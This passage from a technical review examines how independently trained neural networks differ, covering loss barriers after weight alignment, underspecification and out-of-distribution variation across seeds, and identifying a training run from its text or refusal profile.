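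The search barely changed the orderings from weight matching and adjusted the rotation only slightly. When it started from weight matching, it removed the barrier on CIFAR-10 within two passes through the data, but without that start a barrier remained after 15 passes. In these small networks, the weights alone were enough to find most of the alignment, without any data.

### Public models with up to seven billion parameters

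Li and Shen applied a similar search to much larger models that other developers had released, but they transform both networks instead of one. They prove that any pair of transformations has the same effect as a suitable transformation of one network alone, so the improvement from transforming both must come from making the search easier. They define the barrier as the highest loss on the path minus the average of the losses at the two ends.

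| Pair of models | Plain averaging | Weight matching | Earlier learned matching | Li and Shen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| ViT-L | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |

The two versions of ViT-L, a large vision transformer for ImageNet, have accuracies of 85.8 and 83.0 per cent. After alignment, accuracy never fell below 69.4 per cent at the points Li and Shen sampled along the path between them. Without alignment, it fell to 0.1 per cent, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories. Alignment lowered the barrier from 3.74 to 0.18 for the largest Pythia pair, with 6.9 billion parameters. Higher barriers remained for other pairs, including 0.55 between two models with 1.8 billion parameters and 1.53 between two versions of OLMo-7B.

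Li and Shen describe the 0.18 for Pythia-160M as near zero, and it is a remarkable drop from 6.28. But it is weaker evidence that the two models are alike than it looks, because nearly all the improvement comes from the search. Weight matching produced most of the improvement for the small vision transformers, but it does almost nothing here and makes two of the Pythia pairs worse. For each Pythia-160M model, the search can adjust one rotation in 768 dimensions and two 64-by-64 matrices for each of 144 heads. That is up to about 1.5 million numbers, which it tunes on roughly 400 million tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

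The search keeps the two ends of the path fixed but can change every network in between, and it seems to have fitted those networks to Wikipedia articles. Li and Shen also measured the barrier on WikiText's test set. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The two Pythia-160M models have perplexities of 71.3 and 64.7. A tenth of the way along the path, perplexity is only 45.4, and it then climbs to 82.5. Merely connecting two similar models would not explain a drop so far below both. The loss rises by 0.60 from the path's lowest point to its highest, more than three times the reported barrier.

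Tests on other material support this reading. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-410M scores 81.5 per cent, the merged model 60.0 per cent, and a plain average without alignment 31.5 per cent. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical knowledge, the original scores 66.4 per cent, but the merged model scores 55.7 per cent, hardly better than the plain average at 55.4 per cent. Li and Shen suggest that a longer search might preserve more of these abilities.

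A search for a good path may help create the path it finds. Stitching had a similar problem, because connectors trained on the task could join layers that had little in common. The search still fails for some pairs, as the OLMo models show, so a low barrier depends partly on the models. The pairs in this study also differ in more than their random seeds. One model in each Pythia pair, for example, was trained on a version of the text with duplicates removed. The small barriers therefore don't show how far apart two models would be if they differed only in seed.

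### High barriers between identical functions

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them after alignment. For example, a network with one hidden ReLU unit, an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1 returns x for any positive x. Changing the weights to 10 and 0.1 leaves the function the same, but the average of the two versions has weights of 5.5 and 0.55 and returns about 3x. If the second version instead has weights of 100 and 0.01, the average returns more than 25x.

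Zhao and colleagues prove that this kind of rescaling can make the barrier between two perfect solutions arbitrarily high, even when a continuous path of perfect solutions connects them. Under some further assumptions, reordering the units of the rescaled layer doesn't lower the barrier. Very high barriers require very large weights, which weight decay discourages, so this may be uncommon in practice. Still, a barrier is informative only to the extent that the researcher has accounted for every change that preserves the function. A barrier can also accompany a real difference, since language models without a linear connection have in some cases generalized differently.

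### Low barriers without matched units

According to the usual explanation, wide networks are easier to connect because their neurons can be ordered in more ways, so a good ordering is more likely to exist. Ito and colleagues tested this by averaging wide networks without reordering their neurons. The table gives the average loss of accuracy at the midpoint, in percentage points.

| Network and data | Times normal width | Without reordering | With weight matching |
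|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The results varied too much between pairs to establish that weight matching does harm, but they show that very wide networks can be averaged without it and stay accurate. Accuracy also stayed high when Ito and colleagues shuffled the units at random before averaging.

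For example, suppose two networks have four ReLU units each but use only two of them, and not the same two. The first has weights (1, −1, 0, 0) for both input and output, and the second has (0, 0, 1, −1) for both. Both networks return their input x. Their average has weights (½, −½, ½, −½) for both input and output, so each pair of units contributes x/4 and the network returns x/2, which is correct except for its scale. The averaged network contains the two originals side by side at reduced strength, so it behaves like an ensemble of them.

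Ito and colleagues found that wide networks come close to this arrangement. Most units in a layer are nearly inactive, the active units of two runs overlap less as width grows, and one run's weights give almost no response to the other run's signals. At layer ℓ, the averaged network then produces about

(½)^ℓ × (output of A's layer ℓ + output of B's layer ℓ)

The shrinking factor doesn't change which category scores highest, but it makes the probabilities too even. The loss barrier therefore disappears only after Ito and colleagues multiply the final scores by a constant, which they chose using a fifth of the test images. The effect also depends on strong weight decay, which keeps most units inactive. Reducing the weight decay from 0.003 to 0.0001 brought back large barriers for VGG-11 and ResNet-20.

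In this case, the two runs are connected because they use different units, which is nearly the opposite of the reordering conjecture's premise. An ensemble can work well when its members make different mistakes, so good performance halfway between two networks doesn't show that they give the same answers.

Runs can also become compatible without reordering if each unit has a fixed role. Developers can try to arrange this by fixing some of the weights to the same constants in every run, so that the units are no longer interchangeable, but this sometimes fails. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) explains why. A unit with no connection to a certain pixel, for example, can often reconstruct that pixel's value from neighbouring pixels, so on real images it may be able to fill the same roles as any other unit. Roles are more consistent when the units differ greatly in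 how large their weights must be to detect a given feature, because training then tends in every run to assign the feature to the unit that needs smaller weights.

### Pairs and whole sets of runs

If independent runs were all the same network with its units shuffled, one could sort every run into a single common order, and all of them would then be connected. An alignment between two runs is much weaker evidence, because each pair may need its own. Sharma and colleagues distinguish the two claims:

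- **Weak linear connectivity:** for any two networks in a set, some reordering of one connects it to the other.
- **Strong linear connectivity:** each network in the set has a single reordering, and after everyone has been put in order, all pairs are connected.

With ten networks, the weak claim allows a different alignment for each of the 45 pairs, while the strong claim requires a single alignment for each network that works with all the others. Merging three or more networks at once requires the strong claim to hold. Sharma and colleagues argue that earlier experiments had supported only the weak claim.

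Sharma and colleagues tested strong connectivity by aligning networks A and B to a third network, C, and then measuring the barrier between A and B. In VGG-16 and ResNet-20, this barrier fell as the networks became wider, but it stayed much higher than when they aligned A and B directly. They conjecture that strong connectivity holds for very wide networks. The failure at ordinary widths doesn't refute this, because a better method might find orderings that theirs missed.

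A reordering that aligned two fully trained VGG-16 networks also aligned their earlier checkpoints, with error barriers of 3 to 8 percentage points throughout training. It worked equally well for other networks that branched off from the same two runs after the sensitive early period. A reordering that aligns two runs therefore seems to work throughout their training, even if it doesn't extend to a third run.

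Theus and colleagues cite an analysis by Ito and colleagues, which found that alignments from weight matching transfer from one pair of networks to another better than alignments tuned on the loss. This may be because tuned alignments fit peculiarities of the path between two particular networks.

### Models trained with different optimizers

A change of optimizer alters the structure of the weights in ways that no reordering can undo. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, compared AdamW, the standard choice for large models, with Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts each update so that it changes a weight matrix by similar amounts in all directions. They summarize a matrix by its stable rank:

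stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

where σ₁, σ₂, … are the amounts by which the matrix stretches its different directions, starting with the largest. A high value means that the matrix uses many directions about equally. In one layer of a small GPT-2 model, it was about 61 after training with AdamW and 140 after training with Muon.

Zhang and colleagues first connected GPT-2 models that had about 30 million parameters, shared an optimizer and differed only by seed, using five datasets and five seeds. After learned matching, the straight-line barriers were 0.26 to 0.45 for AdamW and 0.18 to 0.43 for Muon. Because only the seed differs, these results show better than the public models do how far apart two runs of one recipe remain after alignment. When they added a trainable bend to the path, as in the 2018 work, the barriers fell to 0.01 to 0.06.

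A bent path also connected an AdamW model to a Muon model. The loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 at the reported points, and the stable rank rose steadily from one end to the other. A low-loss path can evidently join networks whose weights have quite different structures. The bend is itself a trained network, so the low loss along the path is mainly evidence about the shape of the loss landscape and only weak evidence that the two end networks are alike.

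In theory, the outcome depends on the network's width. AdamW and Muon limit the size of the weights in different ways. Zhang and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer, all the perfect solutions within one optimizer's limit form a single connected set. They also construct a case with only two hidden units in which AdamW and Muon reach separate sets of perfect solutions. Any path between those sets, straight or curved, reaches a loss of at least ½.

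## Testing on unfamiliar inputs

Most of the comparisons so far used inputs similar to the training data. Training adjusts a network based only on its outputs for such inputs, so two independently trained networks can agree closely on them and still have learned rules that give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the training data contain these two cases:

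- From "The doctor visited the lawyer yesterday", does it follow that the doctor visited the lawyer? Yes.
- From "The judge slept", does it follow that the judge danced? No.

A network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another could learn to answer yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. It could also learn to work out who did what to whom. These rules can both be right on other pairs, but they give different answers on whether "The lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "The doctor visited the lawyer". If the training data contain almost no pairs of that kind, both rules have nearly the same loss, and chance events in training can determine which one the network learns.

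D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on new examples similar to the training data. Their simplest illustration is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.4 with D = 10 and β = 2.3 with D = 0.5 both give growth of 0.3 per day, but at the peak 40 per cent of the population is infected in the first case and 0.9 per cent in the second. A program that fits the model to early data returns one pair or another depending on its starting values.

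Networks can also fail on unfamiliar inputs because the training data contain a misleading clue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the marks help classify the training data, every well-trained run should learn to rely on them. Under underspecification, by contrast, some runs fail and others succeed, which a researcher can discover only by training several.

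### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) give the best-known demonstration in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT-Base 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top.

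On familiar MNLI pairs, all 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the pairs on average. Of the 9,815 pairs, all the runs got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. The table covers pairs where the first sentence contains every word of the second but the second doesn't follow from it. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

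| Example | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12 | 72 | 45 |
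| The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Accuracy across the runs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on the simple swap of subject and object in the first row. A run that scores near zero answers "entailment" almost every time, as the word-overlap rule would, rather than guessing. All the runs scored between 93 and 98 per cent on pairs where that rule gives the right answer.

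The last row is different because all 100 runs failed on passive sentences. That failure comes from something the runs share, such as the pretrained model or the training data, so a new seed is unlikely to fix it.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many equally low points, so small random differences in training determine which one a run reaches. They expected even more variation if pretraining were repeated too. D'Amour and colleagues later pretrained BERT-Large five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MNLI. The 100 resulting models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on familiar pairs, but their HANS scores varied widely, and the pretraining seed accounted for part of the variation. A model's rank on MNLI was almost unrelated to its rank on HANS (a correlation of 0.07).

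### The same split in the weights and the late layers

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found traces of these differences without unfamiliar sentences. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs along the straight line between the weights of every two of the 100 BERT models.

The usual loss barrier compares the loss along the line with the loss at its two ends, so it can miss a bump in the middle. If the loss runs 0.50, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30, 0.50, it never rises above its value at the ends, but the third point is 0.10 higher than the second and fourth. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line. Grouping the models by this gap produced two clusters, with low gaps within each cluster and high gaps between them.

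The 12 models in the smaller cluster largely treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words. The other 88 were sensitive to sentence structure, but they tended to accept any complete clause of the first sentence as true, and so to infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". On the HANS pairs where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer, the larger cluster averaged 30.1 per cent and the smaller one 9.6 per cent.

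Models that share a strategy are thus linearly connected, while models with different strategies mostly are not. Differences in the order of units don't seem to explain the barriers. When Juneja and colleagues used Ainsworth and colleagues' method to match units within each attention head, the best match left every unit in place, as one might expect since all the models started from the same pretrained weights.

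The two clusters also differ on familiar pairs, where they score 84.4 and 83.9 per cent. This gap is small but 2.5 times the standard deviation within a cluster. Models near the boundary between the clusters show intermediate behaviour. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, two clusters appeared again, but scores on familiar inputs matched them more closely than scores on unfamiliar inputs did. On a third, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, one model out of 48 was separate from the rest and generalized better. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters and did better than BERT on HANS.

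More fine-tuning would not necessarily have helped the weaker models. In the duplicate-question task, models near the boundary between the two clusters moved towards the larger one as training continued, while those deep inside either cluster moved further in.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found that the split appears in the networks' late layers. They compared the ten models that did best on the word-overlap pairs with the ten that did worst, again using only familiar MNLI data. All the models came from the same pretrained weights, so their layers could be stitched together without a connector. Stitching two models together anywhere in about the first three quarters of the network reduced accuracy almost not at all. Beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply when a good generalizer was joined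 to a poor one, but very little when both models were of the same kind. CKA also separated the two groups only in the late layers.

So the copies seem to build much the same features early on and use them differently at the end. This is good evidence that stitching and CKA can detect a difference that barely affects accuracy on familiar inputs. It is weaker evidence that these methods could have revealed the difference without HANS scores, since Brown and colleagues used those scores to choose the extreme models and did not try to sort all 100 without them. Someone who finds a barrier or a stitching penalty between two runs still needs to test them on unfamiliar inputs to learn what it means.

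### Photographs, stereotypes and matching shapes

Image classifiers show the same pattern as BERT on MNLI. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, 30 times from one checkpoint. They tested both sets on artificially damaged ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

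| Test images | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On images with some kinds of damage, the spread in accuracy between runs is more than ten times as large as on ordinary images. A run's accuracy on ordinary images also did not reliably predict its accuracy on damaged ones, so choosing the best run on ImageNet would not have chosen the most robust one. Churn between ResNet-50 runs was 24.5 per cent on ordinary images of the categories that appear in ObjectNet and 50.9 per cent on ObjectNet itself. Part of that increase comes from lower accuracy, because runs can differ more often when more of their answers are wrong.

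D'Amour and colleagues also tested for gender stereotypes. They fine-tuned each of the five pretrained BERT-Large models 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They then compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. If a model relies on stereotypes, the gap between the two ratings will follow the share of women in each profession. The correlation between the gap and that share ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, although their scores on the task itself only ranged from 0.87 to 0.90.

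In a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy was between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent and the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. More accurate models were not noticeably more or less stereotyped in either task. Models that shared a pretraining seed tended to rely on gender to a similar degree, so some of the difference between models arose before fine-tuning.

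Sellam and colleagues found the same in the MultiBERTs. The models' gender-bias scores for pronoun resolution averaged 0.45, with a spread of 0.11 between pretraining seeds, compared with about 0.05 expected if the seed made no difference. The first two seeds' scores differed by 0.203. Training BERT again in the same way might therefore have produced a model considerably more or less biased than the published one.

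Data order alone can have a similar effect. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image models to judge whether two objects in a picture are identical. The models started from CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions, so the only random element was the order of the examples. One set of vision transformers, fine-tuned on pictures of squiggles, judged nearly all new squiggles correctly. Most seeds also scored close to 100 per cent on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, but one seed in five did much worse on all three. Among ResNet-50 models fine-tuned on handwritten characters, two seeds in five fell behind in the same way.

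Those proportions are very rough because each setting had only five seeds. Only these two settings showed a clear gap on all three unfamiliar tests, and they also generalized best within their architectures. The main results are medians over five runs, so they don't show that one or two of the five failed.

### Abilities that only some runs acquire

In several of these experiments, the runs fall into groups instead of spreading evenly around an average. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) studied such two-peaked results with far more seeds than usual.

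One experiment trained small language models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit all the questions in the training data: move the main clause's auxiliary verb, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for a sentence like "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move", and only the first is correct English. Other sentences in the training data gave indirect support to one rule or the other. When 90 per cent of those sentences favoured the correct rule, most of the 80 six-layer models, each trained from a different seed, scored 100 per cent on sentences where the rules differ, but some scored 0. Even when all of the supporting sentences favoured the correct rule, some runs learned the wrong one.

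A larger experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues gave its last attention layer and its output layer new random weights, then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the data, nearly every run scored close to 0. At 10 per cent, some runs stayed near 0 while others reached 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, every run scored around 25 per cent or higher.

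Random guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, so a score of 0 means the model did not answer in the required format and is little evidence of what it knew. The seeds that scored 0 mainly lacked the ability to produce a valid answer. The 80 runs also shared almost all of their starting weights, so they only approximate independent training runs.

When scores form two peaks, one for runs that learn a skill and one for runs that don't, progress can look more sudden than it is. Suppose a fifth of runs learn a skill at one model size and three fifths learn it at the next, and that a successful run scores 90 per cent and a failed one 0. The average rises from 18 to 54 per cent, but a researcher who trains one model of each size may see a jump from 0 to 90, no change, or a fall from 90 to 0. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits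 and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, while the most common score jumped.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in ordinary language models, the PolyPythias runs. In one task, the model reads a sequence of numbers, then most of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next number. Some runs of the smallest models never learned to do this. With 160 million or 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size learned it, though at different points in training. Larger models typically learned it earlier.

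Within a run, the probability of the correct number stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive saved checkpoints. To find out why, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the one just before. This recovered most of the improvement, so the runs that lacked the skill had probably not yet learned which parts of the text to attend to. The results also mean that two runs can differ at the same checkpoint simply because one is ahead. The main results use a single prompt per task, although tests with several prompts agreed with them.

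### Whether scale narrows the spread

A larger model is more likely to learn a given skill, but this does not always make training runs more alike. If each run succeeds with probability p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest when half the runs succeed and zero when all fail or all succeed. As models grow, the variance between runs can therefore rise before it falls.

The experiments show both halves of that curve. In the repetition task, the differences in final outcome disappeared at 160 million parameters. In the MMLU experiment, the mixture that split runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model into two groups brought every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter version to around the guessing level or above. But in the question task, the larger models varied more. Runs with three layers clustered around 70 per cent, apparently because they were too small to apply either rule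 consistently. Runs split between 100 and 0 per cent only with six layers, when each run became more systematic.

The results for image classifiers are also mixed. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test. Its runs varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast and on ObjectNet. BiT's runs all started from the same pretrained checkpoint, so the comparison, if anything, understates how much independently trained large networks would vary.

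Scale seems to reduce the spread between runs when it makes one solution nearly certain, but not when the data leave two good solutions open. That fits the stability of the *PolyPythias* runs, since average performance on familiar text depends on thousands of things that every run learns. But stable averages don't show that runs agree on a particular rule that the text seldom tests. Different runs of a billion-parameter language model still refuse different requests. The language models in these experiments had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unknown how much of the spread persists in the largest current models.

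### Telling a real difference from noise

Jordan showed that most of the variation in accuracy on a familiar test set can come from the limited number of test images. Unfamiliar tests are often small, so the same could be true of them, but it doesn't explain most of the variation among the BERT models. Their average accuracy on sentences with swapped subjects and objects was 19 per cent. If all runs had the same chance of getting a given sentence right, and their errors on different sentences were independent, the standard deviation between runs would be at most √(0.19 × 0.81 / n) for n sentences. That is 3.9 percentage points with only 100 sentences, whereas the actual standard deviation was 17 points.

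The sentences in such a test follow one template, so a network tends to get them right or wrong together. This is why the spread between runs is so large. It also means the result is strong evidence about one construction, but not about grammar in general.

When the spread is smaller, a permutation test can help show whether the runs differ by more than luck. For each image, the researcher randomly reassigns the errors among the runs, recalculates every run's accuracy, and repeats this many times to see how much variation luck alone produces. D'Amour and colleagues used this kind of test on their classifiers and found that the variation on ordinary ImageNet photographs was consistent with luck (p = 0.20 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT). On ObjectNet, it was larger than luck would explain (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT). Some runs are better than others on ObjectNet, though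 typically by only a fraction of a percentage point.

In other cases, the variation may be due to chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers of skin conditions, whose accuracy seemed to vary more within certain skin types than overall. To test this, they shuffled the skin-type labels among the images. For one type, with 437 images, accuracy often varied as much on random groups of the same size (p = 0.29). For another, with 798 images, it rarely did (p = 0.03). But they tested four skin types, so the chance that at least one would give a value that low by luck was about 11 per cent, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

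The scoring method can also exaggerate a difference. If a 40-digit sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model with 99 per cent accuracy per digit gets about 67 per cent of sums right, and one with 95 per cent accuracy gets about 13 per cent. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with the loss, which has no such cut-off. The results still had two peaks in the addition, MMLU and question tasks. They confirmed this for the MMLU and question tasks with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest single-peaked distribution. The training loss in the MMLU experiment had only one peak, so the split was specific to the skill.

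Researchers who train too few runs may see no spread at all. If 12 per cent of runs follow a different strategy, as among the BERT models, there is a 53 per cent chance that none of five runs will follow it. With 25 runs, the chance falls to 4 per cent.

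## Recognising a run from its outputs

Training runs that share a recipe can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. If a run's peculiarities are consistent enough, an observer who sees only its outputs should be able to tell which run produced them. In the usual version of this task, the observer has sample outputs from each of k candidate runs and must identify which one produced a new set of outputs. Random guessing succeeds 1/k of the time. A run fingerprint is a measurable trait that lets the observer do much better than guessing, even when all the candidates share a recipe. The trait must differ between runs and stay much the same within a run, so an odd sentence that a model produces once by chance is no use.

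### Telling runs apart by their text

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) had several language models each continue the first 50 characters of a million web pages. They trained two classifiers to identify which model wrote a text. One uses only how often each word or word fragment occurs. The other, a pretrained transformer, also uses word order.

With six public models of 7 billion parameters from different developers, the classifier using word counts identified the right model for 49.2 per cent of texts and the transformer for 85.0 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. Some of the clues were trivial, such as formatting symbols, fragments of Chinese characters, and strings of X's that hide personal details. These probably reflect how each developer prepared the training text.

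Suzuki and colleagues removed such clues by training their own models on the same 100 billion tokens. Each comparison involved three models, so guessing would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. All the models had a billion parameters, except those in the first row.

| What differed between the three models | Word counts (%) | Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Size (0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters) | 39.0 | 55.6 |
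| Learning rate | 39.4 | 49.4 |
| Weight decay | 37.9 | 43.0 |
| Initialization and data order | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Initialization only | 38.0 | 39.9 |

With 10,000 test texts, guessing would nearly always score within a percentage point of 33.3%, so even 38.0% is clearly above chance. But each row depends on only three models, so one unusual model could account for much of a result.

Word counts distinguished runs better when only the data order differed than when only the initialization did, and about as well as when both differed. But they still beat chance when only the initialization varied, so Suzuki and colleagues go too far in suggesting that initialization doesn't affect word frequencies. They do seem right that the seed mostly affects vocabulary. Taking word order into account added only 1.6 points when the seed varied, compared with 10 when the learning rate did.

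Data order could leave such a mark because a network fits its most recent training data best. Chang and colleagues used this effect to check the data order of some runs of 150-million-parameter models. Early in training, each model's loss was about 0.30 lower on the last 50 batches it had seen than on the last 50 it would have seen under any other order. That difference makes the correct token about 35 per cent more probable.

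Fine-tuning can also leave detectable differences in a model's outputs. Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one base model on the same instructions in different orders, and the transformer identified the right copy for 40.3 per cent of texts. Its accuracy was about the same (40.8 per cent) for three different base models fine-tuned in the same order.

Runs become harder to tell apart as training goes on. In a further experiment, Suzuki and colleagues trained models on 1 trillion tokens and tested the transformer classifier at six points, starting at 10 billion. Its accuracy fell during training, both for models that differed only in data order and for models that differed only in initialization. They attribute this to the models increasingly learning the same distribution of text. This agrees with Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that runs of larger models grow more alike late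 in training. A falling learning rate may also contribute, because it weakens the influence of the latest batches.

### How weak evidence adds up

A classifier that is right for only 40 per cent of texts can still be useful to an observer who has many texts from the same run. Suppose it picks the right one of three runs for 40 per cent of texts and each of the wrong ones for 30 per cent. If the observer counts its answers on n texts from one run as votes, the right run leads each wrong one by 0.1n votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.83√n.

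For 100 texts, that is a lead of 10 with a standard deviation of 8, so a given rival still comes out ahead about one time in ten. For 1,000 texts, the lead is 100 and the standard deviation 26, so a given rival almost never comes out ahead. This assumes that errors on different texts are independent and that the classifier doesn't favour one run. The number of texts needed grows with the inverse square of the lead per text, so if fading halves the lead, the observer needs four times as many texts. Identification remains possible unless accuracy falls to chance.

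Longer texts help in the same way. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify eight models from different families after paraphrasing their answers and removing formatting, capitalisation and punctuation. Accuracy was 22 to 27 per cent with 50 words and about 50 per cent with whole answers, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Similar models were harder to separate. On unaltered answers, accuracy was 81 per cent for the eight families but only 61 to 72 per cent for pairs of Llama models, where guessing would score 50. The researchers didn't compare runs that differ only by seed.

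How easily a model can be identified also depends on the prompts. Modarres and colleagues identified the right model for 95 per cent of answers that gave arguments or advice, but for only 36 per cent of answers that rewrote a given text, where the prompt determines most of the content. An observer who can choose the prompts should use ones that leave the candidates room to differ.

### Refusal rates as a profile

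One such behaviour is refusing a request. Chang and colleagues started with base models from *DataDecide*, which has three one-billion-parameter runs for each of 25 data recipes, all trained on 100 billion tokens. They post-trained every base model twice on the same data, changing only the order of the examples, which gave 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models. Each model answered the same 3,212 prompts 20 times, and an automatic judge marked every answer as a refusal or not.

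A model's refusal profile lists its refusal rate on each prompt. The table gives the average correlation between two models' profiles, corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

| What the two models share | Pairs | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and recipe | 75 | 0.984 |
| Recipe, but not the run | 300 | 0.811 |
| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 |

A different pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the recipe lowers it by only another 0.032. Before the experiment, Chang and colleagues had predicted that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes.

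All three correlations are high partly because some prompts draw refusals from nearly every model and others from almost none. For 1,212 prompts built from recurring components, Chang and colleagues estimated each component's average effect on each model and subtracted it. The correlation within a run was still 0.946, but it fell to 0.421 between runs of one recipe and 0.365 between recipes. Two runs therefore agree much more on which prompts generally draw refusals than on particular cases.

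Two runs from one recipe seldom disagree completely about a prompt, though. In a typical pair, one model refuses at least 90 per cent of the time and the other at most 10 per cent on only about seven prompts. Two models from the same run almost never differ this much. The difference in profile between runs consists mostly of many moderate differences in refusal rates.

Judging errors could inflate the correlation within a run more than between runs, because two models from the same run often give nearly identical responses and the judge may mislabel both in the same way. The judge made many mistakes, mainly by counting refusals as answers. By its labels, the models answered 53 per cent of the time on average, but a correction based on human labels reduced this to 28 per cent. To test whether such mistakes explained the result, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models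 without knowing which model had written them. On their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher within a run than between runs, compared with 0.203 on the judge's labels for the same responses. The difference is therefore probably real, but with only 100 prompts, the 95 per cent interval for the estimate from human labels is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294.

### Naming the run and naming the recipe

To test identification, Chang and colleagues took one post-trained model from each of the 75 pretraining runs as a reference. They then matched the other model from each run to the reference with the most similar profile. All 75 matches were correct, whereas a random guess would have a 1 in 75 chance of being right. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, 98 per cent of matches were still correct.

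The test works so well because every pair of models from the same run had a higher correlation than any pair from different runs of the same recipe. The 50 prompts also provide a lot of evidence, since each model answers each prompt 20 times, for a total of 1,000 answers per model.

Identifying a model's recipe was much harder. The reference for each recipe was the average profile of four models from two of its runs, and the task was to match the two models from the third run to their recipe. This succeeded for 24 of 50 models, where guessing would get two right. Correlations between models from the same recipe overlap heavily with those between models from different recipes, so a model's nearest match often comes from another recipe. The test is also rather harsh because some recipes are very similar; three, for example, mix the same two sources in different proportions.

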